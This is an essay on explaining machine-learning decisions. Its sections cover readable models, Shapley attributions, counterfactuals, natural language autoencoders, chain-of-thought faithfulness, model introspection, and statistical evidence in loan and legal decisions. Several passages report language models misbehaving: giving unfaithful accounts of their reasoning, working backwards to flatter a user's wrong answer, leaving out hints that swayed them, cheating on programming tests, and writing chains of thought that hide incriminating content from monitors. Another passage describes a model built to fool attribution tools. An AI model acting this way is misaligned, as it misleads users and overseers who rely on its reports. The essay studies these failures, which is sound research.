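In *LAVA*, Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) trained the model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, on about a million examples with features such as the VM's location and size. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining errors, and sums their outputs to make a prediction. An engineer can follow a VM through any single tree, but has to follow it through all of them to see where the prediction came from.

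Google compiled the model into Borg rather than running it on separate servers. Borg would have managed those servers too, so a failure in either Borg or the servers could have brought down the other (Worah and Maas, 2025, *Solving virtual machine puzzles*). A typical prediction within Borg takes 9 microseconds.

This speed lets Borg update its predictions while a VM is running. In one example, a VM's expected lifetime is 0.2 days when it starts. If it is still running after a day, the prediction is four more days, and after seven days it is ten more. Without updates, even rare errors accumulate. If the model misclassifies 1% of long-running VMs as short-lived, and Borg places 70 supposedly short-lived VMs on a machine over time, Ling and colleagues calculate a better than even chance that at least one will run for a long time and keep the machine occupied.

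Google's engineers thus limit the damage from bad predictions without having to read the rules behind them. In the version deployed across its data centres for one type of VM, Google also uses the predictions only to choose between machines that score equally on more important criteria. In five production trials, the share of empty machines rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. These figures also come from Google, and they measure something different from the 0.7% for the AlphaEvolve rule.

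This approach works well when a system can correct its mistakes with little harm. Borg soon detects that a VM has run longer than predicted, and the error wastes some capacity. But a hospital that wrongly sends a patient home may find out too late to help them.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that important decisions call for a model people can read from the start. A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin points out that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's decisions gives one person in ten a wrong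 account of their decision, and those people can't tell that it is wrong.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful features. One of her example models predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences at any age. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use.

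Rudin's argument relies partly on the fact that very different models can be equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from 30, and many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well. Rudin argues that when so many good models exist, at least one is likely to be readable. The pneumonia results fit this argument, and so do many of Holte's one-feature rules. But the argument offers no guarantee, since Holte's one-feature rule did far worse than the decision tree on chess endgames.

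Rudin acknowledges that finding a good readable model can take a lot of computation and expert work. Companies that profit from keeping their models secret also have little reason to look for one.

The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. If two credit models are equally accurate but one relies on missed payments and the other on renting, reading either one shows how that model works, but not which feature really matters.

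Readable models can also become too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues applied their method to hospital readmissions, using 3,956 features for each patient. The model had 4,456 terms, so they showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, four of the six were counts of earlier hospital stays. This short list is useful to a doctor, but it leaves out thousands of others.

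The case for readable models is weakest for images and language. A single pixel or word usually means little by itself, so a list of weights would not help. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, such as one bird's head with another's. People can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily why. Nobody has built a fully readable model that can do what a large language model does.

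### Dividing a prediction among its features

When people can't read a model, they can run it on different inputs and compare the outputs. Shapley attribution uses such comparisons to divide a prediction among the features. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and their software, SHAP, is now widely used.

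Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for an applicant with neither of two features, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone, and 60% with both. An applicant with both features has a risk 50 points above the starting value. To divide these points, add the features one at a time in each possible order:

- If A comes first, A adds 20 points and B then adds 30.
- If B comes first, B adds 10 points and A then adds 40.

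A's average is (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points, and B's is (30 + 10)/2 = 20. With *n* features, the general formula for feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, where |*S*| is the number of features in the set and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction from only those features. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so for many models the software has to estimate the sum.

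The attributions always add up to the full difference, but they can hide how the features work together. In the example, A alone adds 20 points, B alone adds 10, and the combination adds another 20, which the method splits equally between them. A second model that predicts 10% with neither feature, 40% with A, 30% with B and 60% with both gets the same attributions of 30 and 20, although the effects of its features just add together.

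Someone also has to decide how to treat a feature as missing. Suppose half of all applicants have both A and B, and the other half have neither. The model ignores B and predicts 60% with A and 10% without it. The average prediction is 35%, so for an applicant with both features, there are 25 percentage points to divide between A and B. One version of the method averages over real applicants who share the known features. Knowing B then reveals A, so each feature gets 12.5 points, even though the model never uses B. Another version fills in missing features independently, using values from other applicants. This correctly gives A all 25 points, but it requires running the model on applicants with A and no B, even though no such applicants exist.

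### What would have changed the decision

Attributions don't show what would have led to a different decision. Suppose the lender in the first example refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%. Without A, the applicant's risk would be 20% and the lender would approve the loan. Without B, it would be 30% and the lender would still refuse, even though B accounts for 20 points.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, search for the changed input *x*′ that minimises

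*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the changed input *x*′, *y*′ is the output the person wants, and *d* measures how far *x*′ is from the original input *x*. A large *λ* makes reaching the wanted output more important than keeping the change small.

Anyone with access to the model can check such an explanation by running the changed input. In the pneumonia project, an explanation such as "this patient would count as low-risk if he had asthma" would have exposed the problem.

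But there are often many possible explanations. In the credit model with four features, any three led to a refusal, so an applicant with all four would have to lose two to be approved, and any of the six pairs would do. The pair the software reports depends on how *d* compares, say, a year in a job with £1,000 of income.

A change that would win approval in the model may also be impossible to make without changing other features. Suppose an applicant to the same lender has missed a payment, has another loan and wants a large loan for her income. Her score is −2.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.3, and the lender refuses her because it is above zero. A higher income would remove the 0.6 for a large loan and lower her score to −0.3, enough for approval. But if she raises her income by changing jobs, she gains the "new job" feature, which adds 0.8 and brings her score to 0.5, worse than the original 0.3.

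### When attributions mislead

For images, attribution methods often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network learned, so a good map should change completely. Maps from some methods changed, but those from others, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly did. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. People may find such a map convincing because it outlines a bird, even if it shows nothing about how the network recognised the bird.

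Developers can also design a model so that its attributions are misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that used race to classify real people but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. SHAP and LIME, a similar tool, test a model largely on artificial inputs, so their explanations could hide the model's reliance on race.

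Attributions can also mislead when the model wasn't designed to deceive. Suppose a model predicts risk from income alone. Its average prediction is 15%, and it predicts 20% for one applicant. Shapley attribution assigns the 5-point difference to her income. But she can't tell from this whether earning slightly more would lower her predicted risk, because the model's curve could be rising or falling at her income. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the output.

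Attributions can still suggest what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used attribution maps to find that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. They confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

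### Turning activations into sentences

Saliency maps and Shapley values assign importance to inputs. Activation patching can test what happens inside a network, but each question takes a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make this easier by translating a language model's activations into English.

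The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation, here a list of numbers from one layer, and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. Nobody has to supply a correct description, although the copies are first trained on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. A penalty for drifting too far from the writing style learned from these summaries keeps the descriptions readable.

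Anthropic's post *Natural language autoencoders* reports that its method scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. It also reports that the method's descriptions became more informative during training, but that the rate of invented details in them did not fall.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that recovering an activation from its description doesn't show that the description explains it correctly. For example, a description might link an activation to words of apology and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words of apology are enough for the second copy to recover the numbers, the description would score equally well without the claim about bad news, or with a false claim that the model is guessing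 the reader's social class.

This argument is conceptual, and its example assumes that the added claim has no effect on the recovered numbers. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives the argument some support. They removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions, and removing a true claim worsened recovery more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on closeness to the right subject, and that true claims raise it only because they are usually closer. The results were noisy, and the experiment did not cover claims about the model's reasoning.

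Even an obvious mismatch between a description and the text is hard to interpret. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It calls such a description "implausible" instead of false, because the network might conceivably be representing something about dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them in other ways. In one test, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influences the choice of rhyme.

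Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. They would report the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from any claim about what the activation does, and treat that claim as unverified until an experiment supports it.

Some claims are hard to test even then. The descriptions sometimes indicate that a model believes it is being tested, although the model has not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the frequency of these descriptions changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic or changed the relevant activations. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activations only represented how artificial a prompt looks.

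## When a language model explains its answer, does it report the real cause?

Language models can describe their own reasoning in plain English, which no X-ray classifier or credit score can do. If the descriptions were accurate, asking would be the easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested their accuracy on simple addition. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, worked out 36 + 59, and then asked the model how it had got the answer.

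The calculation ran along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the result by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, like an entry in a memorised addition table. It was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it favoured answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Llama3-8B's rules for ranges and remainders narrow down an answer in much the same way.

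The model, however, wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it correctly gives 95. But the researchers found that the model had used the estimate instead of carrying the 1, so only the part of its account about 6 and 9 has some basis in what it did.

The researchers also confirmed that the table entry affects the model's output. The same entry was active in a journal citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When they replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Their tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, so they can't fully rule out a hidden carrying step.

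### Why the account and the calculation can differ

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually caused the output. When a model answers an addition question with "95" and then explains its answer, it produces the explanation in a second calculation, which starts from the text so far, including the question and the "95". The model's training data contain many descriptions of carrying the 1, and probably very few of estimating a sum and looking up its last digit at the same time. The model is therefore very likely to describe carrying the 1, however it calculated the answer.

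Information about how the model produced its answer may still be available when it generates an explanation, because attention heads could copy traces of the first calculation into the second. But ordinary training doesn't specifically reward this copying, because the people who write and rate explanations don't know what happened inside the model.

A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, seems more trustworthy because the answer can depend on it. Sometimes it describes the real calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, a trace of its internal computation showed that it did work out the square root of 64. But in another problem it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do reliably without a calculator. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote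 0.8 as the cosine, although the true value is about 0.755 in radians. To a reader, this looks like a calculation that confirmed the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match it.

### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a model's calculation takes a lot of work for each example. An easier test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features systematically influenced models' answers but weren't mentioned in the chains of thought.

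*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the usual score as a formula. In words, it is

mention rate = (answers that switched to the hinted option and whose explanation credits the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Suppose a hint moves 200 of 1,000 answers to the hinted option, and the hint is given as a reason in 50 of those 200 explanations. The mention rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 answers, even if the hint is mentioned and rejected in their explanations.

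Some of the 200 answers might have switched without the hint. If a model changes 6% of its answers when rerun, and spreads them evenly over three other options, about 20 answers will switch to the hinted option by chance. A faithful explanation of those 20 wouldn't give the hint as a reason. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version of the test that reduces this problem. Its questions are open-ended, so a random change is unlikely to match the hint. The model otherwise gets these questions right, and the hints point to wrong answers. Another language model then judges whether the explanation gives the hint as a reason.

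In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six types of hint to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail wasn't a sign that an explanation was complete. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

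*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result in arithmetic. The training problems came with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training procedure substantially raised the mention rate, so low rates are not inevitable.

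### Tests on newer models

Young tested the six types of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each type. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, or about 29%. In those 10,276 runs, the mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its mention rate better than its size did.

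How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged appeals to consistency in 35.5% of cases and sycophantic hints, which invite the model to agree with someone, in 53.9%. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

These percentages depend partly on the classifier. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three classifiers and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophantic hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A ten-point gap between two models therefore means little, although the choice of classifier is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 40% and 90%.

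Young also searched for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The word counts alone are weak evidence for this. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the thinking text may contain the words only because it repeats the question. But the gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions that researchers using probes found models that settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

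OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the new model has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information.

Baker and colleagues, who found the model that stopped its programming tests early, argue that a chain of thought can help people detect misbehaviour even if it is an imperfect record of the computation. If a model writes that it is going to cheat in half of the cases where it does, a monitor can catch many of those cases, but a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating isn't proof of honest work.

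### What an omission leaves open

Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that when an explanation doesn't mention a hint, this doesn't show that the model made up a story without using the hint. He gave four small language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three of the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

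The model may have written these explanations from the question and the chosen answer alone, or the expert's opinion may have influenced them without being mentioned, for example by making the argument for the chosen option more confident. Reading more explanations can't show which happened, because they don't mention the expert in either case.

A better test would change how the network represents the expert's choice while it is writing the explanation, and check whether the explanation changes to match. But almost any interference with a network changes its output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the effect of a matched control:

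specific effect = effect of changing the cue − effect of the control

In one test, he looked for a pattern in the activations that indicated which option the expert had named. As a control, he repeated the procedure after shuffling the experts' choices, so the resulting pattern contained no information about the real choices.

The shuffled-data control showed that most of the effect in one model had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. The real pattern identified the expert's choice very accurately, and changing it had the largest effect in the study, larger than changing a random pattern with similar geometry. But changing the pattern from the shuffled data produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Without this control, a researcher might have accepted the comparison with the random pattern as proof.

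None of the three main models passed all the checks. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real change and the control differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that he has not established whether the explanations use the cue, because the cue could affect them through a part of the network he didn't test.

A user gets a misleading explanation either way, but the distinction matters more to a developer who wants to improve the explanation. If the cue already affects the explanation, training may only need to teach the model to mention the cue. Otherwise, training also has to connect the explanation to the earlier calculation.

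### Can a model detect changes inside itself?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) tests for such a connection by changing a model's activations and asking the model about them. He sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The description of the internal state is accurate.
- It depends causally on that state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
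- The influence is internal, and the model couldn't have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before or while reporting it, and doesn't simply turn an impulse to write "love" into the word "love".

In one experiment, Lindsey obtained a pattern that represents capital letters by recording a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control text. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added this pattern to them, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named concepts in this way about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected them at the best layer and strength.

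In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and a faithful explanation would need this kind of link.

Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, that injection is an unnatural situation, and that models may make up the other details they report. He also has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

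*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of a network produce such reports. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open-weight models named the right position in 44% to 66% of cases on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These rates aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the researchers first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. False alarms were also common in some versions of the test. When the positions were labelled with shuffled digits, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

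The researchers found two groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers combined the router heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the gate heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the first position. Resetting the gate heads to the values they have without an injection suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still supplied a position. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the internal change, as Lindsey's second condition requires.

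### Simpler explanations for these results

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a convincing test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning information about the model's internal state that nobody could get from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple probes that saw only the input, before the network's layers had processed it, did at least as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the accuracy of the models they tested fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The earlier successes therefore don't show that the models had privileged access to their internal states.

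Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that in those experiments, "researchers changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. They added a third type of trial, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept and the researchers left the activations alone. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told explicitly how to tell the two apart. This suggests that they were detecting anything unusual, rather than injections specifically. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so we don't know whether those would make the same mistake.

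Zou and colleagues reply that detecting something odd can count as introspection under Lindsey's conditions, as long as the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. They also found that random patterns of the same strength didn't let the models locate the injection, so the size of the disturbance can't explain their results.

This is partly a dispute about what counts as introspection. Even on the more generous view, a model that can notice that someone has injected the concept of shouting is still far from being able to explain an answer. To describe how it added 36 and 59, Claude would have to report two ordinary calculations running at once.

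### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train models to give better explanations. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They got the correct answers for training by running the model with and without the hint. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary questions.

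Training still changed the model's behaviour somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the training data taught it to write that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the trained model now answers B both times, that explanation is no longer true. The researchers looked at cases like this, where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. The model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements told in the first or third person, and 63% for requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. If it had only memorised the training data, it would have described its old behaviour.

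Activation patching suggests why. With the penalty, the explanation seems to reuse part of the calculation that produces the answer. Changes to the activations that shifted the model's answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. A model trained without the penalty had a correlation of only 0.53, and its explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the model giving them. With the penalty, the explanations also changed to match when other training changed the model's behaviour, without new examples of correct explanations.

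This is the most promising result so far, but it covers a narrow kind of explanation. Somebody has to name the cue first, and the model only predicts what would happen without it. Claude could correctly predict that changing 59 to 58 would change its answer to 94 and still give the wrong account of how it adds. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have complete access to their own internal calculations.

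Developers can also make a model's description of its behaviour accurate by changing the behaviour. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful self-description as consistency between a model's behaviour and what it writes about that behaviour. If a model follows users' hints but writes that it ignores them, developers can train it either to admit following them or to stop. Training it to stop is better for the user when the hint shouldn't affect the answer.

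### People make up reasons too

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. No shopper gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

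Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outside observer would, using common beliefs about why people choose things. A language model learns the same beliefs from human writing, so it can produce the same kind of explanation without having examined the thing chosen.

Researchers can investigate a model far more thoroughly than a shopper, although the comparison doesn't make the model's explanations any more reliable. They can run the same model on the same question with and without a hint, and the model has no memory of the first run. They can also change its activations between runs. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare many shoppers and infer that position had affected some of them.

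### Judging an explanation by its content

One can also argue that an explanation need not be faithful. On this view, it should give justifying reasons, which count in favour of an answer whether or not they caused it. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid if each step follows, even if the idea came to the mathematician in a dream. Claude's account of carrying the 1 wrongly describes how it added 36 and 59, but it still gives a good reason to believe the answer is 95.

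People often answer questions about themselves this way. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's account of self-knowledge, in which people work out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Someone who asks a colleague why a bridge is safe probably wants to hear about the bridge, and would learn little from a description of the colleague's neurons.

Judging an answer by its stated reasons works well when the reader can check them. Anyone with a calculator can see that 0.8 is the wrong cosine, without knowing that the model worked backwards from the user's answer. It works less well when the question is open to argument and a fluent model can defend either side. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, naming a different expert's choice would often have produced a different answer, along with reasons for it. A reader who examines only one set of reasons cannot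 notice this.

The content of the explanation is also little help in predicting how the model will do on other questions. Carrying the 1 works for numbers of any length, so a developer who believed Claude's explanation might expect it to add ten-digit numbers as reliably as short ones. Combining an estimate with a memorised last digit might not be as reliable for long numbers, because the estimate has to be close enough to settle all the other digits.

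## Is a statistical pattern a good enough reason for a decision about a person?

A decision to refuse a loan is harder to check than a model's arithmetic, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant can still ask for the reason, but that question has several meanings, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

### Three questions about one refused loan

Take the applicant who has missed a payment, has another loan and wants a large loan for her income. The small credit model gives her a score of 0.3, which is a 57% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. If she asks why, she could mean any of these:

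- What caused the output? Her three features did. Without any one of them, her risk would have been below 50%.
- Why did the designers trust the rule? This is the rule's warrant. Suppose they tested it on loans kept out of training, and about 57 of every 100 borrowers with her score defaulted.
- What counts in favour of refusing her? This asks for a justifying reason.

A lender that refuses everybody whose surname begins with Z knows what caused each refusal but can't justify the rule. If it instead uses a neural network that did well in tests, it can justify using the network but may not know what caused a particular refusal.

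The lender can also have the first two answers without the third. Suppose it adds the brand of the applicant's phone to the model, and the predictions improve. It can now name the phone as a cause and show that the rule works, but it hasn't explained why owning a certain phone counts against lending to someone. Saying that a cheap phone is a sign of a low income may not explain it, because the lender already has the applicant's income on file and the phone may improve the predictions even among people who earn the same.

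Cristianini observes that in data-driven AI, the reason for a decision no longer matters so long as the resulting action is appropriate. This standard works for recommending a book, because the reader can judge the book. In the loan case, the applicant and the lender disagree about whether the action was appropriate.

Most people would accept that a missed payment is relevant, but it isn't enough to decide whether to refuse a loan. The model estimates a risk of 57%, but that estimate doesn't determine how much risk is too much. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, a limit of 50% makes financial sense. If a default costs five times as much, the lender breaks even at a risk of one in six, or about 17%. Neither calculation includes the harm a refusal does to the applicant, and somebody has to decide whether it should count, because that can't be worked out from loan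 records.

The justification also covers only what the designers tested. The health system's score predicted costs well, but that didn't justify using it to rank patients by need. A limit on average error describes the rule's record over many people, so the lender still has to explain why that record should decide the applicant's case.

### The gatecrasher

Philosophers of law were arguing about this question before lenders used machine learning. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organiser issued no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed. He picks one spectator and sues him for the price of admission.

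In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 501/1,000, or 50.1%, so the organiser should apparently win. Cohen thought this would be plainly unjust. The same evidence applies to everyone present, so the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect from the 499 who had already paid.

Holding everyone liable is wrong 499 times, and holding nobody liable is wrong 501 times. Few people think that two fewer errors justify making 499 people pay twice, although someone who only counts errors could defend the verdict.

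A higher percentage doesn't clearly help. If 990 of the 1,000 climbed the fence, the probability is 99%, but many people still hesitate to hold one spectator liable on that basis alone. Now suppose that only 501 climbed, as before, but a witness who is right 90% of the time testifies that she saw this man do it. The probability is then about 90%. Most people would be more willing to accept this case, although it is more likely to be mistaken than the 99% case. If they are right, the statistical case lacks something other than a high enough probability.

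### What might be missing

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) proposed that the missing element is a causal link. If the man climbed the fence, his climbing caused the witness to see and report it. The figure of 501 has no such link to what he in particular did.

A missed payment and a later default may have a common cause, such as a shortage of money, which would connect the evidence to this borrower even though a future default can't have caused anything in today's records. The borrower's phone is harder to justify as evidence. If people with that phone default more often because many of them work in a declining industry, the correlation is weak evidence about an owner who works elsewhere. On this account, a lender needs to know why a correlation holds before using it against someone, and the training procedure doesn't show why.

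Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, look at whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb. But the attendance figures would have been almost the same, and a court relying on them would still have held him liable.

Judging people by a statistical pattern can weaken their incentive to behave well. If a court will hold a spectator liable for not paying because most of the crowd didn't pay, whether or not he did, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, a lender that scores borrowers on missed payments gives them a reason to pay on time, but a lender that scores them on the type of phone they use gives them a reason to buy a different phone.

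Sensitivity is a hard standard for any prediction to meet. If 57 of every 100 applicants with this woman's record would default, the model also refuses the 43 who would repay, because it has the same three facts about all of them. More features would separate some of these people, but the model would usually still be left with a group it can't divide further. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out nearly all lending decisions, including those made by experienced loan officers.

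Martin Smith (2018) suggests in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that if good evidence supports a conclusion that turns out to be false, the error needs an explanation. If the witness testified against a man who had in fact paid, we would want to know whether she lied or mistook him for someone else. If the evidence against him was only statistical, we would need no such explanation, because he could simply be one of the 499 who paid. By this standard, the case against the loan applicant is weak, since 43% of people like her repay and it would need no special explanation if she did too.

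### The case for relying on statistics

Frederick Schauer (2003) argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. We trust a witness because people with good eyesight, standing close by in daylight, are usually right about what they saw. A DNA match is persuasive because so few people share a profile. A court that refused to rely on generalisations would have no evidence left.

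This is a good reply to anyone who thinks individual evidence is free of statistics. But even if both kinds of evidence are statistical, the difference that Enoch and colleagues describe remains, because the witness's report depends on what this man did and the attendance figures hardly do.

Defenders of statistical rules also ask what would replace them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a learned model with New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In a simulation, using the model's rankings could have cut crime by released defendants by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42% without more crime. The study also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The results depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have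 done if released, which nobody could observe. The researchers handled this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases.

If these estimates are roughly right, insisting on human judgment would have left thousands of people in jail needlessly. A judge can also give a fluent reason for a decision that came from prejudice. But the model's only advantage in this comparison is that it makes fewer errors. A defendant it wrongly keeps in jail can still ask what justified that decision.

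The gatecrasher case also differs from a loan decision. A court that holds the spectator liable finds that he did something wrong, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant only declines to risk its own money. Insurers charge young drivers more because of what other young drivers did, and many people accept this. So refusing a loan may reasonably require weaker evidence than holding someone liable.

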